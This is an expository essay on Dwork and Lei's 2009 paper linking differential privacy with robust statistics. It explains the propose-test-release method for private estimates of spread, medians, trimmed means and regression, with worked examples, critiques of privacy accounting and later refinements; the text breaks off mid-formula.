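# Dwork and Lei's "Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics" (2009): propose-test-release and private estimation

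## Why private estimation turned to robust statistics

In 2009, the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and the statistician Jing Lei presented *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics* at the ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC). The paper is about publishing statistics on a group of people without exposing any one of them. An estimator is a procedure that works out a property of a population, such as its typical income, from a sample. Statisticians had spent decades building robust estimators, whose values change little when a few data points are wrong or extreme. Dwork and Lei argue that these are "an excellent starting point" for estimators that protect privacy.

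A longer draft with the same title, Dwork and Lei (2008), dated 14 November 2008, gives more of the reasoning. In earlier work on private data mining, researchers had to rethink standard algorithms one by one. Dwork and Lei hoped that the designers of robust statistics had already done much of that rethinking. They report success with every robust estimator they tried, including a regression method they chose because its analysis looked so complicated.

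The idea came from the statistician Werner Stuetzle, who is thanked in both versions. According to the draft, he suggested the link before differential privacy was invented, and Dwork and Smith (2009), in *Differential Privacy for Statistics*, cite a private communication from him in 2004, two years before the definition appeared in print. Chaudhuri and Hsu (2012), in *Convergence Rates for Differentially Private Statistical Estimation*, credit Dwork and Lei with the first work to identify the connection. The intuition is that neither a robust analysis nor a private one should depend much on any single record, the first because the record may be a typing error and the second because it belongs to a person whose privacy needs protecting.

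### Differential privacy and the Laplace mechanism

Suppose a trusted curator holds a data set with one record per person and wants to publish results from it. Two data sets are neighbours if they have the same size and differ in one record. A randomised procedure K gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[K(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

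The probabilities come only from the random choices inside the procedure, with the data held fixed. With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so swapping one person's record for any other raises the probability of any outcome by at most about a tenth of its value, plus δ. Dwork and Smith have in mind values of ε such as 0.01 or 0.1, sometimes ln 2 or ln 3, and call the choice "essentially a social question".

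The second parameter, δ, must be tiny. A curator who published the whole record of one person chosen at random from n people would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, but the chosen person would have no protection. Dwork and Lei therefore require δ to shrink faster than the inverse of any polynomial in n.

The standard way to meet the definition is to add noise. The global sensitivity GS of a statistic f is the most that changing one record can move f, over all possible data sets. Laplace noise, Lap(b), has density exp(−|x|/b)/(2b) and average size b. In 2006 Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith showed that publishing f(D) + Lap(GS/ε) gives differential privacy with δ = 0. This holds because the density of the output at any value r is proportional to exp(−|r − f(D)|·ε/GS). Replacing D by a neighbour shifts f(D) by at most GS, which changes the exponent by at most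 ε and the density by a factor of at most e^ε.

Counts suit this method well. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 patients have diabetes and a curator wants to publish that count with ε = 0.1. Changing one record alters the count by at most 1, so the noise is Lap(10). The published count is off by 10 on average, and by more than 30 with probability e^(−3), about 5 per cent. An error of 10 patients shifts the diabetes rate by 0.1 percentage points. The noise doesn't grow with the number of patients, so it matters less in a larger data set.

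### Where worst-case noise fails

If records may lie anywhere between 0 and M, the global sensitivity of the median is M, the whole range. For example, the five records {0, 0, 0, M, M} have median 0, but changing one of the zeros to M moves the median to M. At ε = 0.1, the curator would have to add Lap(10M) noise, whose scale is ten times the width of the interval already known to contain the median. If records have no upper limit, the global sensitivity is infinite and this method of adding noise cannot be used.

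But most data look nothing like this. Suppose records can range from 0 to 1,000 and the data set is {48, 49, 50, 51, 52}. Changing any one record leaves the median between 49 and 51. *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* (Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, 2011, the full version of a 2007 conference paper) captures the difference with local sensitivity, the most that changing one record can move a statistic from its value on the actual data set. For the median of an odd number of records, local sensitivity is the larger of the two gaps between the middle record and the records on either side. Here it is 1, while the global sensitivity is 1,000.

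The obvious alternative, scaling the noise to local sensitivity, leaks information about individual records. Consider the neighbouring data sets {0, 0, 0, 0, M} and {0, 0, 0, M, M}, which both have median 0. No single change can move the median of the first, so its local sensitivity is 0 and the curator publishes exactly 0. The second has local sensitivity M, so the curator publishes 0 plus a large random number. A nonzero output therefore rules out the first data set. Such an output has probability 0 on the first and 1 on the second, which forces δ = 1. Nissim and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that the amount of noise must itself be insensitive to any one record.

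### Robust estimation and the influence function

Robust statistics grew out of a different worry, that real data are messier than statistical models allow for. In *Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1973) collected reports on the frequency of gross errors, such as misplaced decimal points or measurements of the wrong subject, and concluded that it was normal for 5 to 10 per cent of the values in a data set to be wrong. He also described a case of mild contamination, in which a tenth of the observations come from a normal distribution with three times the spread of the rest. The efficiency of the mean then falls to about 70 per cent, which amounts to wasting roughly 30 per cent of the data. A trimmed mean, which discards a fixed share of the data at each end and averages the rest, can stay above about 95 per cent. The median is less efficient on clean data, but it tolerates wrong values in up to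 half the sample.

The influence function puts a number on this. Let T(F) be the value that an estimator T approaches as the sample from a distribution F grows. Mix into F a small share t of data placed entirely at a point x, and write the mixture as (1 − t)F + tΔₓ. The influence function is the rate at which the estimator starts to move:

IF(x; T, F) = lim (t → 0) [T((1 − t)F + tΔₓ) − T(F)] / t.

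If F has mean μ, the mixture has mean (1 − t)μ + tx, so the influence of x on the mean is x − μ, which grows without limit as x moves away from μ.

By contrast, the influence of x on the median of a standard normal distribution depends only on the sign of x. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function and φ the density. If x is positive and t is small, the contamination lies above the new median m, so m solves (1 − t)Φ(m) = 1/2. Differentiating at t = 0 gives an influence of 1/(2φ(0)) = √(π/2), or about 1.25. If x is negative, the influence is −√(π/2).

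The course notes *Estimates Viewed as Functionals*, from the University of British Columbia, work through both cases and show that adding one record to n others moves an estimator by about the record's influence divided by n + 1. Adding a record of 1,000,000 to 999 draws from a standard normal distribution moves the mean by about 1,000 and the median by about 0.00125.

The influence function is close to what a privacy researcher needs, since local sensitivity also measures the effect of one record. In their draft, Dwork and Lei start from estimators whose gross error sensitivity, the largest absolute value of the influence function, is finite. Whether it is finite depends on the distribution as well as the estimator. For the median, they require positive density at the median. A population split evenly into two clumps with a gap between them violates this condition, and one record can then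 move the sample median across the gap however large the sample is, as in {0, 0, 0, M, M}. For the trimmed mean, they require a positive and continuous density wherever the data can fall. Where these conditions hold, local sensitivity shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

Chaudhuri and Hsu later proved that low influence is closer to a requirement for private estimation than a convenient starting point. They show that, for small ε and δ, any private version of an estimator must err on F or on some distribution close to F. The result has to consider several distributions because a procedure that ignores the data and always outputs the right answer for one distribution is perfectly private. The error is at least proportional to the gross error sensitivity, measured at a small fixed amount of contamination, divided by εn. For the mean of data between 0 and a, this lower bound is of order a/(εn).

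### Likely data and all data

Robustness alone does not guarantee differential privacy. A theorem about robustness assumes that the data come from a distribution close to a well-behaved one, and its conclusion holds with high probability over the draw of the sample. Differential privacy must hold for every pair of neighbouring data sets, including those that a well-behaved distribution would almost never produce. Even a normal distribution can occasionally produce a sample in which changing one record moves the estimate a long way. In {0, 0, 0, M, M}, changing one 0 to M moves the median from 0 to M, and the person whose record makes that difference is entitled to the same protection as everyone else, however unlikely the data were.

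A finite influence function gives the curator a good guess at how much noise will be enough, but not a guarantee. Dwork and Lei therefore check the guess on the actual data with a private test and publish no estimate if the test fails, a method they call propose-test-release. Privacy then holds for any dataset, and only accuracy depends on the statistical assumptions. This seems the right arrangement, because the curator can prove that the procedure is private but can't be sure that the data satisfy the assumptions.

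### The existing alternative: smooth sensitivity

Nissim and colleagues had already found another way to use low local sensitivity safely. Write LS(D′) for the local sensitivity at a data set D′, and d(D, D′) for the number of records in which D and D′ differ. The smooth sensitivity of a statistic at D is

S(D) = max over all D′ of LS(D′) · e^(−β·d(D, D′)).

The maximum S(D) includes every dangerous data set, but discounts each one more the farther it is from D. Changing one record of D changes each distance by at most 1, so it changes S by a factor of at most e^β, and the amount of noise reveals little about any one record. With β = ε/(2 ln(2/δ)), publishing the statistic plus Laplace noise of scale 2S(D)/ε gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy. The curator always publishes an answer, and on favourable data the noise is much smaller than global sensitivity requires. For n evenly spaced points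 between 0 and 1, the noise on the median is of order 1/(ε²n), ignoring a factor that depends on δ, instead of 1/ε.

Avella-Medina (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Parametric Inference*, showed that the influence function can be used to bound the smooth sensitivity of a broad class of robust estimators. The curator then doesn't have to compute the smooth sensitivity itself, which is often very hard.

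Dwork and Lei admired the theory but found its general techniques difficult to work with, and called their own approach "quick and dirty" by comparison. In the conference paper, they also object that smooth sensitivity can be surprisingly non-robust. They write that when a curator releases a median, a single exponentially distant outlier may cause noise exponential in n, even if the local sensitivity is 0.

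The objection is right about the noise but wrong about its cause. By construction, changing one record can change the noise scale by a factor of at most e^β, so a single outlier cannot inflate it much. Suppose 10,001 records all equal 0, the permitted range runs from 0 to Λ, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Then β is about 0.0034. At least 5,000 records must change before one more change can move the median by Λ, so the noise scale is about 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ · Λ. Moving one record to Λ reduces the number of changes needed by one and raises the noise scale by about a third of 1 per cent.

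The noise scale grows in proportion to Λ, from about 0.66 when Λ is one million to about 660,000 when Λ is one trillion. An exponentially distant outlier can occur only if the curator has allowed an exponentially wide range, and that range requires the same noise even if no such outlier occurs. The curator also cannot set Λ to the largest record in the data, since that would reveal something about the person it belongs to.

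On this reading, the complaint is that smooth sensitivity needs a reasonable range fixed in advance, which is a real limitation. Dwork and Lei present their median algorithm as the first private one that works when nobody knows the range beforehand. This would have been impossible with δ = 0. Chaudhuri and Hsu proved that if the true median may lie anywhere in an interval of length R, any private procedure with δ = 0 has an expected error of at least R/(4(2 + e^(εn))) for some distribution. With 100 records, ε = 0.1 and R equal to one million, this bound is about 11. With an unlimited range, no finite error bound can hold for every distribution.

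## Publishing the spread of a data set: propose, test, release

A curator who doesn't know the range of the data needs some idea of its scale before adding noise to other statistics. An error of 10 hardly matters for annual incomes in dollars, but it would make heights in metres useless. Dwork and Lei therefore begin with spread, and their procedures for location and regression rely on the result. They measure spread by the interquartile range (IQR), the distance between the lower and upper quartiles. The IQR is robust because an adversary who corrupts fewer than a quarter of the records can't make it arbitrarily large.

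Dwork and Lei's Algorithm S is the simplest case of propose-test-release (PTR). The proposal is a bound on local sensitivity. If the data set satisfies the bound by a sufficient margin, the curator adds noise scaled to the bound and publishes the result. Otherwise, the output is ⊥, meaning "no reply".

### The proposal

Dwork and Lei bound the relative change in the IQR by working with its logarithm, because the right size for an absolute bound depends on the spread that the curator is trying to find. Their 2008 draft explains the idea with base 2. If no single change can double or halve the IQR, its logarithm to base 2 moves by at most 1, and adding Lap(1/ε) noise to the logarithm is enough for privacy. But at ε = 0.5, half of the answers would be wrong by a factor of more than 2.6.

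Algorithm S uses the smaller base 1 + 1/ln n, where n is the number of records. H(D) is the logarithm of the IQR to this base. The proposal is that changing one record moves H by at most 1. With 10,000 records the base is about 1.109, so moving H by 1 changes the IQR by about 11 per cent. The bound is the same for every data set of size n, so choosing it reveals nothing about the records.

A smaller base would reduce the noise further. But the IQR of a random sample varies by chance, by a proportion of order 1/√n, and with a bound tighter than this, ordinary data would fail the test. For 10,000 records, 1/√n is 1 per cent, well below the bound of 11 per cent. Dwork and Lei note that a bound only slightly looser than 1/√n would also work, and they did not look for the best one.

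### The test and the release

The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Divide the number line into bins of width 1 with edges at the whole numbers, and find the bin that contains H(D).
2. Count the smallest number of records that must change for H to leave this bin. Call the count A(D).
3. Add Lap(1/ε) noise to A(D).
4. If the noisy count is at most (ln n)² + 1, refuse. Otherwise publish IQR(D) × (1 + 1/ln n)^z, where z is a fresh draw from Lap(1/ε).
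5. After a refusal, repeat the steps with every bin shifted by half its width. If this also ends in a refusal, output ⊥.

The curator uses the count in place of local sensitivity. If moving H out of its bin takes at least two changes, H falls in the same bin for every neighbour of D, and the proposal holds. We call such a data set safe. The bins must not depend on the data. If the curator instead counted the changes needed to move the IQR by 11 per cent from its current value, changing one record would shift both the starting point and the target, and could alter the count by far more than 1.

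If the IQR lies near the edge of a fixed bin, changing a few data points can move it out of the bin, even if the data are well behaved. The algorithm therefore also uses a shifted grid, so that every number lies at least a quarter of a bin from the nearest edge in at least one of the two grids.

The algorithm adds noise to the count because a refusal is also an output and can reveal information about the data. If the count were exact, whether the algorithm answered would distinguish with certainty between a data set just above the threshold and its neighbour just below.

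An IQR of 0 has its own bin. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 records are 0 and the rest are positive. At least 1,501 records must change before the upper quartile is no longer 0, so the data set passes the test easily. Since the noise multiplies the IQR, the published value is exactly 0. This is safe because every neighbouring data set also has an IQR of 0.

### Why the algorithm is private

The proof starts by showing that the count changes by at most 1 when one record changes. If neighbours D and D′ lie in different bins, a single change takes either of them out of its bin, so both counts are 1. If they lie in the same bin, we can take D out of it by changing D into D′ and then making the A(D′) changes that take D′ out. Hence A(D) ≤ A(D′) + 1, and likewise A(D′) ≤ A(D) + 1. The noisy count is therefore private at level ε, by the argument for the Laplace mechanism.

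A refusal depends only on the noisy count, so its probability differs between neighbouring data sets by a factor of at most e^ε. A published number depends on both the noisy count and the noisy logarithm. If D is safe, each contributes a factor of at most e^ε, for a total of at most e^(2ε).

If D is not safe, its count is 1, and it passes only if the noise exceeds (ln n)². The probability of this is

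½ · e^(−ε(ln n)²) = ½ · n^(−ε ln n).

The noise on the IQR may then be too small to hide one person's record, and the proof assigns the whole probability to δ.

With two grids, the privacy loss is greatest when the first refuses and the second releases, which gives ε + 2ε = 3ε. The probabilities of passing an unsafe data set on the two grids add up to n^(−ε ln n), so Algorithm S is (3ε, n^(−ε ln n))-differentially private. Treating the grids as two separate releases would give 4ε, which is what the draft's theorem states, although its proof gives 3ε.

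Most of this applies beyond the IQR. Dwork and Lei define a PTR function by the same properties: its probabilities of refusing to answer on neighbouring data sets are within a factor e^ε of each other, its output probabilities on a safe data set are within a factor e^(2ε) of those on any neighbour, and an unsafe data set passes the test with probability at most δ. Any such function with a bound chosen in advance is (2ε, δ)-differentially private.

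### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 records closely follow a standard normal distribution, and ε = 0.5. The quartiles are at ±0.674, the IQR is 1.349, and H is 2.904. The threshold for the noisy count is (ln 10,000)² + 1, or about 86.

On the whole-number grid, the bin from 2 to 3 corresponds to an IQR between 1.229 and 1.362. Widening the IQR by 0.013 moves it out of that bin. Records near the upper quartile lie about 0.0003 apart, and moving one record from the middle of the data to the far right pushes the quartile up by one record, so about 43 such changes are enough. The noise on the count has an average size of only 2, so the test on this grid almost certainly fails.

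On the shifted grid, the bin from 2.5 to 3.5 corresponds to an IQR between 1.294 and 1.434. The easiest way to move the IQR out of this bin is to narrow it by 0.055, which takes about 177 changes to the data, so the test passes. The curator publishes 1.349 × 1.109^z, with z drawn from Lap(2). Half of the published values fall between 1.17 and 1.56, within a factor of 1.15 of the truth, and one in twenty is wrong by a factor of more than 1.85. The whole procedure satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1.5 and δ ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁹.

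Dwork and Lei prove that if the population has positive density at both quartiles, the answer converges to the true IQR and refusals become extremely rare. They acknowledge in their draft that convergence is slow. The noise shrinks only like 1/ln n, so even with 100 million records, half the answers would be off by a factor of more than about 1.08. The rest of the paper uses the answer mainly as a first estimate of scale, and it is accurate enough for that.

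If ε is 0.1 instead of 0.5, δ rises to about 2 × 10⁻⁴. This is twice 1/n, which is too large by Dwork and Lei's own standard. The formula gives a δ below 1/n only when ε is greater than 1/ln n, or about 0.109 for 10,000 records. For any fixed ε, δ falls below 1/n once n is large enough.

The threshold does not depend on ε, although the noise does. A curator could correct this by fixing δ first and setting the threshold at 1 + ln(1/δ)/ε. For δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.1, this gives about 139, and the shifted grid would still pass about 99 per cent of the time. For the same δ and ε = 0.5, it gives about 29, low enough for even the whole-number grid to pass. But at ε = 0.1, half the answers would be wrong by a factor of more than 2.

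### What a refusal means

Algorithm S should refuse to answer for some data sets. Suppose three quarters of a population have incomes spread evenly between $0 and $30,000, and the rest earn very close to $100,000. The upper quartile falls in the gap between the two groups. A sample of 10,000 contains about 2,500 high earners, with a standard deviation of about 43. If it contains slightly fewer than 2,500, the IQR is about $20,000, and if slightly more, about $90,000. In roughly 95 per cent of samples, changing 86 or fewer incomes would move the quartile across the gap, and with ε = 0.5 Algorithm S almost always refuses.

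Dwork and Lei defend this outcome by arguing that high sensitivity may show that the statistic is uninformative for the data at hand, in which case "there is no point in insisting on an outcome". The draft gives the example of an IQR that would double if the curator deleted one record, and so doesn't describe the data set as a whole. They compare this outcome to that of an algorithm that looks for a plane separating two classes of points, which does no disservice by reporting that no good plane exists.

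The defence works for the income sample but not for every refusal. With 1,000 records that follow a standard normal distribution, changing one record moves the IQR by about 0.2 per cent, so the statistic is stable and informative. But even if the IQR starts in the middle of a bin, changing about 30 records is enough to move it out, and the test's threshold is about 49. The algorithm will almost always refuse, because the sample is too small for the test to confirm that the IQR is stable.

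Passing the test shows that the statistic is safe to publish, but not that it is informative. In samples of one million from the same income distribution, the number of high earners has a standard deviation of about 433, and the threshold is 192, so about two thirds of samples pass. Roughly half of those have an IQR near $20,000 and the rest have one near $90,000. Changing 192 records would not move either figure much, but a fresh sample may well produce the other one.

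A refusal also uses up privacy budget. Two failed grids use 2ε and leave the analyst with no estimate. A curator who must always publish something can use smooth sensitivity instead, as *Differential Privacy for Generalized Entropy Indices of Income Inequality* (2026) does.

PTR also can't achieve δ = 0, because Laplace noise has no upper limit and an unsafe data set therefore always has some chance of passing the test. If one passes, the privacy loss can be large. Suppose one person's record determines whether the IQR in the income example is $20,000 or $90,000. If that sample passed at ε = 0.5, the published figure could be about 1,500 times as likely under one version of the record as under the other.

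The count may also be hard to compute, though it is easy for the IQR. After sorting the records, the curator slides an interval as wide as each bin edge's value along them, which takes time proportional to n. In general, the curator has to search all possible data sets for the nearest unsafe one. Dwork and Lei's regression test is far slower than the IQR test, and they list the difficulty of computing this distance among their open questions.

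### Later versions of the test

Researchers have since changed what the curator tests and what happens after a failure. *Differentially private sub-Gaussian location estimators* (2019), for example, makes failure unlikely by calibrating a PTR median to return a number with high probability at realistic sample sizes, not only as n tends to infinity.

*Generalized PTR* (2023) replaces the test of local sensitivity with a test of privacy loss. The curator picks a mechanism, computes the privacy loss it would incur on the actual data, and runs it only if a private test indicates that the loss is within the privacy budget. For Laplace noise, this is equivalent to the original test because the loss is proportional to the sensitivity. The change matters for mechanisms that do more than add noise to a statistic.

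Wang, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2022), in *Rényi Differential Privacy of Propose-Test-Release*, wanted to use PTR at every step of training a neural network. Over so many steps, the usual sums for ε and δ overstate the total privacy loss. Rényi differential privacy limits an average of the ratio between output probabilities, raised to a chosen power, and these limits add up from step to step. In their version, a failed test leads to a noisier answer instead of a refusal. They show that, if the chance of wrongly passing is small enough, the privacy loss is that of the noisier answer plus that of the test, even though the curator often releases the more accurate answer. The resulting guarantee is tighter than the direct calculation when the chance of a wrong pass is close to the target δ, and looser when it is far smaller. Unlike Algorithm S, their version requires the statistic to have finite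 global sensitivity.

Wang and colleagues tested propose-test-release (PTR) on image classifiers, some of them trained on corrupted data. Training uses gradients to determine how to adjust a network. At each step, they discarded the largest gradients and added up the rest. The number of changes that would make this sum unstable is easy to compute from the sorted gradient norms. PTR gave higher accuracy than noise scaled to global sensitivity in all 42 comparisons, by 0.15 to 11.5 percentage points.

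The largest gain, from 81.3 to 92.8 per cent on clean handwritten digits, is partly due to a weak baseline, which had reached 87.5 per cent even under a stricter privacy budget. The PTR version also restores the discarded gradients whenever the test fails, so smaller noise may not explain all of the improvement.

Asi, Duchi and Talwar (2025), in *On Privately Estimating a Single Parameter*, avoid searching for the nearest unsafe data set when estimating one coefficient in a model such as logistic regression. One record can change the estimate a lot if the function minimised to fit the model is nearly flat at its lowest point, so the curator needs a private lower bound on its curvature. Asi and colleagues derive a formula for how far one changed record could reduce the curvature, then apply it repeatedly until the curvature reaches zero. The number of steps serves as A(D). The curator adds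 Laplace noise to it, subtracts a safety margin and converts the result back into a bound on curvature. If the bound is too low to guarantee stability, the curator outputs ⊥.

This is easy to compute but needs a lot of data. In simulations with ε = 1, the lower bound was zero whenever there were 160 or fewer records per coefficient. Asi and colleagues also predicted incomes from US census data, using 17 coefficients. When their method refused to answer, they used an older private method that adds a random term to the function before minimising it. The error fell substantially only at around 400,000 records.

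PTR can also release a set of names instead of a number. Bastian, Dette and Dunsche (2025), in *Differentially Private Testing for Relevant Dependencies in High Dimensions*, ask whether any two of many variables, such as the activity of different genes, are associated more strongly than a given threshold. They rank the pairs by strength of association and privately choose the place in the ranking with the widest gap. If the gap passes a noisy test of its width, changing one record can't alter which pairs lie above it. The set then has local sensitivity 0, and the curator can use it without adding noise, just as Algorithm S can publish an IQR of exactly 0. If the test fails, the curator switches to a more cautious procedure that doesn't need the set. Bastian and colleagues found this fallback much less powerful on data with a clear gap, and recommend using it alone only when there is clearly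 no gap.

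## Publishing a median, a trimmed mean or a regression line

Dwork and Lei use a private estimate of spread, s, to set the scale of the noise for a median, a trimmed mean and two kinds of regression. If Algorithm S does not return an s, these procedures do not return a result either.

### The median

Algorithm M divides the number line into bins of width h = s·n^(−1/3). It then runs Algorithm S's test, with the same threshold and a second, shifted grid, but counts how many records must change to move the median out of its bin. If the data pass, the curator publishes the median plus Lap(h/ε) noise. The bin width depends on the data only through s, which is already private. Converting heights from metres to centimetres multiplies s, the bin width and the noise by 100, so the choice of units makes no difference.

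The method works for any quantile, so a curator can use a rough value of s to locate the two quartiles, then subtract the lower from the upper to get a better estimate of the IQR.

Suppose 10,000 records follow a standard normal distribution, ε = 0.5 and s equals the true interquartile range, 1.349. The bins are 0.0626 wide and the noise has an average magnitude of 0.125. The sample median typically misses the true median by about 0.0125, so privacy makes the error about ten times as large.

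The method also refuses to give an answer in roughly 40 per cent of samples, allowing for both grids and the noise in s. To pass the test, the sample median must be about 86 records from the nearest edge of its bin. A bin centred on the true median has about 125 records on each side of the centre, but the sample median has a standard deviation of 50 records around the true one, so it is often fewer than 86 records from an edge.

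With 100,000 records, half a bin holds about 580 records, compared with a threshold of 134, so the test usually passes. The noise still averages 0.058, about 15 times the sampling error of 0.004.

Dwork and Lei prove that Algorithm M is consistent: its output converges to the true median as n grows, provided the density there is positive. This does not establish how fast it converges, and Tzamos, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Zadik (2020), in *Optimal Private Median Estimation under Minimal Distributional Assumptions*, point out that Dwork and Lei gave no explicit error rates for finite samples. The noise shrinks like n^(−1/3) and the sampling error like n^(−1/2), so the private median becomes more accurate with more data, but its error grows relative to that of the ordinary median. The larger error comes from the bin width rather than the sensitivity of the median. With 10,000 records, neighbouring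 values near the median are about 0.00025 apart, and the bin is 250 times as wide.

A narrower bin would reduce the noise but leave fewer records between the median and the edges. Dwork and Lei note that h = s·n^(−1/2+γ) works for any small positive γ. With γ = 0.05 and a million records, the noise falls from 21 times the sampling error to about 4 times. The test still usually passes, because the median is at least a quarter of a bin from an edge on the better grid, and a quarter of a bin holds about 270 records, which is above the threshold of 192. With 10,000 records, an entire bin would hold only 85, and the curator would almost always refuse.

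### The trimmed mean

The α-trimmed mean discards a share α/2 of the records at each end. Let Q be the distance between the two cut-off points. In their draft, Dwork and Lei show that changing one record moves the trimmed mean by at most Q/((1 − α)n − 2). The curator adapts Algorithm S to estimate Q instead of the IQR, calls the result s_α, and publishes the trimmed mean plus

s_α · n^κ · z / ((1 − α)n − 2),

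where z is a draw from Lap(1) and κ is a constant between 0 and 1.

The trimmed mean needs no second test, because Q limits its local sensitivity on any data set. The remaining risk is that s_α comes out too low, so the factor n^κ adds a safety margin. The noise is of order n^(−1+κ), much smaller than the median's. For 10,000 standard normal records, α = 0.2 and κ = 1/4, its average size is 0.0032, compared with a sampling error of about 0.010.

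Dwork and Lei say that the margin is large enough, meaning s_α·n^κ ≥ Q, except with a probability of order n^(−c·n^(1/3)) for some constant c. They derive this from their accuracy theorem for Algorithm S, but that theorem gives only the far larger bound n^(−κε ln n). In the example with ε = 0.5, the margin of 10 fails if the Laplace noise in the exponent of s_α falls below about −22, which has a probability of about 7 in a million. This is small enough to serve as δ for 10,000 records, but it is far larger than the stated bound, which would be about 10⁻⁸⁶ with c = 1.

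In the formula, z is also drawn from Lap(1) whatever the value of ε. When s_α·n^κ equals Q, changing one record can then multiply the density of the output by e instead of e^ε. Drawing z from Lap(1/ε) corrects this. The noise in the example then doubles to 0.0064, which is still below the sampling error, and the total privacy loss becomes 4ε instead of the 3ε stated in the draft.

### Adding up the privacy cost

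All these procedures call one private step after another, and the total cost determines how small ε must be at each step. Dwork and Lei call a sequence of attempts that ends with the first answer other than ⊥ a cascade. Suppose a procedure has K levels, each using the output of the level before, and makes up to J_k attempts at level k. They prove that the whole procedure is (ε′, δ′)-differentially private with

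ε′ = (K + ΣJ_k)ε and δ′ = (ΣJ_k)δ.

As with Algorithm S, every attempt adds ε to the total privacy parameter for its test, and at most one attempt per level adds another ε for publishing a number. Algorithm M has two levels with two attempts each, so its total is 6ε, compared with 8ε for four separate releases. The worked example for the median therefore has a total privacy parameter of 3, which means that one record can change the probability of an output by a factor of about 20.

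When a procedure runs several cascades in parallel on the same people's data, their privacy losses add up. This matters most for regression, which has to estimate several numbers at once.

### Two ways to fit a line

In linear regression, each record has an outcome y and a list x of p explanatory values, one of which can be a constant 1 to allow for an intercept. The model is y = xᵀβ plus random error, and the aim is to estimate the p coefficients in β.

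Dwork and Lei's short-cut method turns regression into p median problems. The curator randomly splits the records into blocks of p and solves for the coefficients that fit each block exactly. When p = 2, each fit is the line through the block's two points. The curator then runs Algorithm M on the n/p values for each coefficient. One person's record affects only one block, and therefore only one value in each list. The total privacy loss is 6pε.

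The method becomes less robust as p grows, because each block has p records and one bad record spoils the whole block. If 7 per cent of records are wrong and p = 10, only about 48 per cent of blocks are clean, so the median of the block estimates can be far off.

The other method is a private version of an estimator due to Hampel, which chooses β to minimise

Σ |y − xᵀβ| / ‖x‖.

It can be more accurate than the short-cut for a given sample size. For p = 2, the coefficient vectors that fit a record exactly form a line in the plane of possible coefficients, and the record's term in the sum is the distance from β to that line. The gradient of this term always has length 1, however extreme the record is, so each record pulls β towards its own line with the same force, and these pulls balance at the minimum.

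The curator computes the minimiser without noise and keeps it secret. Algorithm S then estimates the spread of each coefficient across blocks, and these estimates set the side lengths of the cells in a rectangular grid. The test measures how many records the curator would have to add or delete before some minimiser fell outside the current cell.

To move the minimum to a given point β, the curator has to add or delete records until the net pull there is zero. Each record changes the pull by at most 1, so the number required is at least the length of the net pull. That length, rounded up, is also enough, because the curator can add records that pull in exactly the opposite direction. On the lines themselves, the sum has a kink and a range of possible gradients, called subgradients, and the length of the shortest one determines the number of records.

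The search is finite because the n lines cut the plane into O(n²) regions, segments and crossing points, and the shortest subgradient is constant on each. Checking each piece takes O(n) time, so the whole test takes O(n³) time with two coefficients and O(n^(p+1)) with p. For 10,000 records, that is roughly 10¹² steps with two coefficients and 10⁴⁴ with ten.

The privacy loss also grows quickly with the number of coefficients, p. Shifting the grid by half a cell in every combination of directions gives 2^p grids, and Dwork and Lei put the total loss at (2^p + 3p + 1)ε. With two coefficients this is 11ε, slightly less than the short-cut's 12ε, but with ten it is 1,055ε, compared with 60ε for the short-cut.

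These totals for Hampel's estimator are too low if the curator uses the noise levels in the paper. Replacing one record counts as a deletion and an addition, so it can change the test count by 2, and the privacy loss with Lap(1/ε) noise is then 2ε. It can also move all p coefficients by a full cell width at once, so the privacy loss from publishing them is pε rather than ε. The corrected total is (2^(p+1) + 4p)ε, which is 16ε for p = 2 and 2,088ε for p = 10. To restore the original totals, the curator would have to double the noise in the test and multiply the noise on the coefficients by p.

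The short-cut takes less computation when there are many coefficients, but it is hardly practical. To keep the total ε at 1 with p = 10, each step must use ε = 1/60. With 10,000 records, the formula for the total δ then gives about 9, which guarantees no privacy because a probability cannot exceed 1. Bringing δ below 1/n would require about 10²⁹ records, unless the curator raises the test threshold to suit the smaller ε.

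### Better medians and means

Avella-Medina and Brunel (2020), in *Propose, Test, Release*, set out to remove the excess noise by abandoning bins. They count the records that must change to move the estimate by more than η from its current value. If the noisy count is high enough, the curator publishes the estimate with noise proportional to η/ε. Suppose the density is at least L near the median. They show that, with probability 1 − 2q, the error of the private median is at most

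√(ln(2/q) / (2nL²)) + O(1/(ε²n)).

The first term is the ordinary sampling error, and the cost of privacy now shrinks much faster than it does.

However, their privacy proof relies on the count changing by at most 1 between neighbours. A count that starts from the current value can change by much more, which is why Algorithm S uses fixed bins. For example, with η = 1 and 200 records at −0.5, one at 0 and 200 at 1, the median is 0, and moving it by more than 1 takes 201 changes. If one of the −0.5s changes to 1, the median becomes 1, and two more changes would bring it down to −0.5. The count has dropped from 201 to 2, so the curator would almost always answer for the first dataset and almost always refuse for its neighbour. The PTR median in *Differentially private sub-Gaussian location estimators* uses the same count and has the same flaw.

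The curator can repair the test by counting the changes needed to reach a data set whose local sensitivity exceeds η, a count that does change by at most 1 when one record changes. The error bound for the median still holds up to constants, because its proof shows that the records near the median are close enough together to keep the repaired count high too. For 10,000 standard normal records, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the repaired test would pass almost every time with η = 0.015. The noise would average 0.03, a quarter of Algorithm M's, and the total privacy loss would be 2ε instead of 6ε. But the curator must know L in advance to choose η, while Algorithm M estimates the scale from the data.

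Avella-Medina and Brunel also estimate the mean of data with occasional extreme values. They split the records into blocks, average each block and apply their private median to the averages. If the data have three finite moments, privacy adds an error of order 1/(ε√n), which is at least as large as the sampling error. If the data also have a density, using about n^(1/3) blocks reduces the added error to order 1/(ε²n^(2/3)). This estimator needs the same repair.

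Tzamos and colleagues found the best possible private median for δ = 0, up to constant factors. They assume that the true median lies between −R and R and that the density is at least L within a distance r of it. To get within a of the median with probability 1 − q, a curator needs a sample of order

ln(1/q)/(L²a²) + ln(1/q)/(εLa) + ln(R/a + 1)/(εLr),

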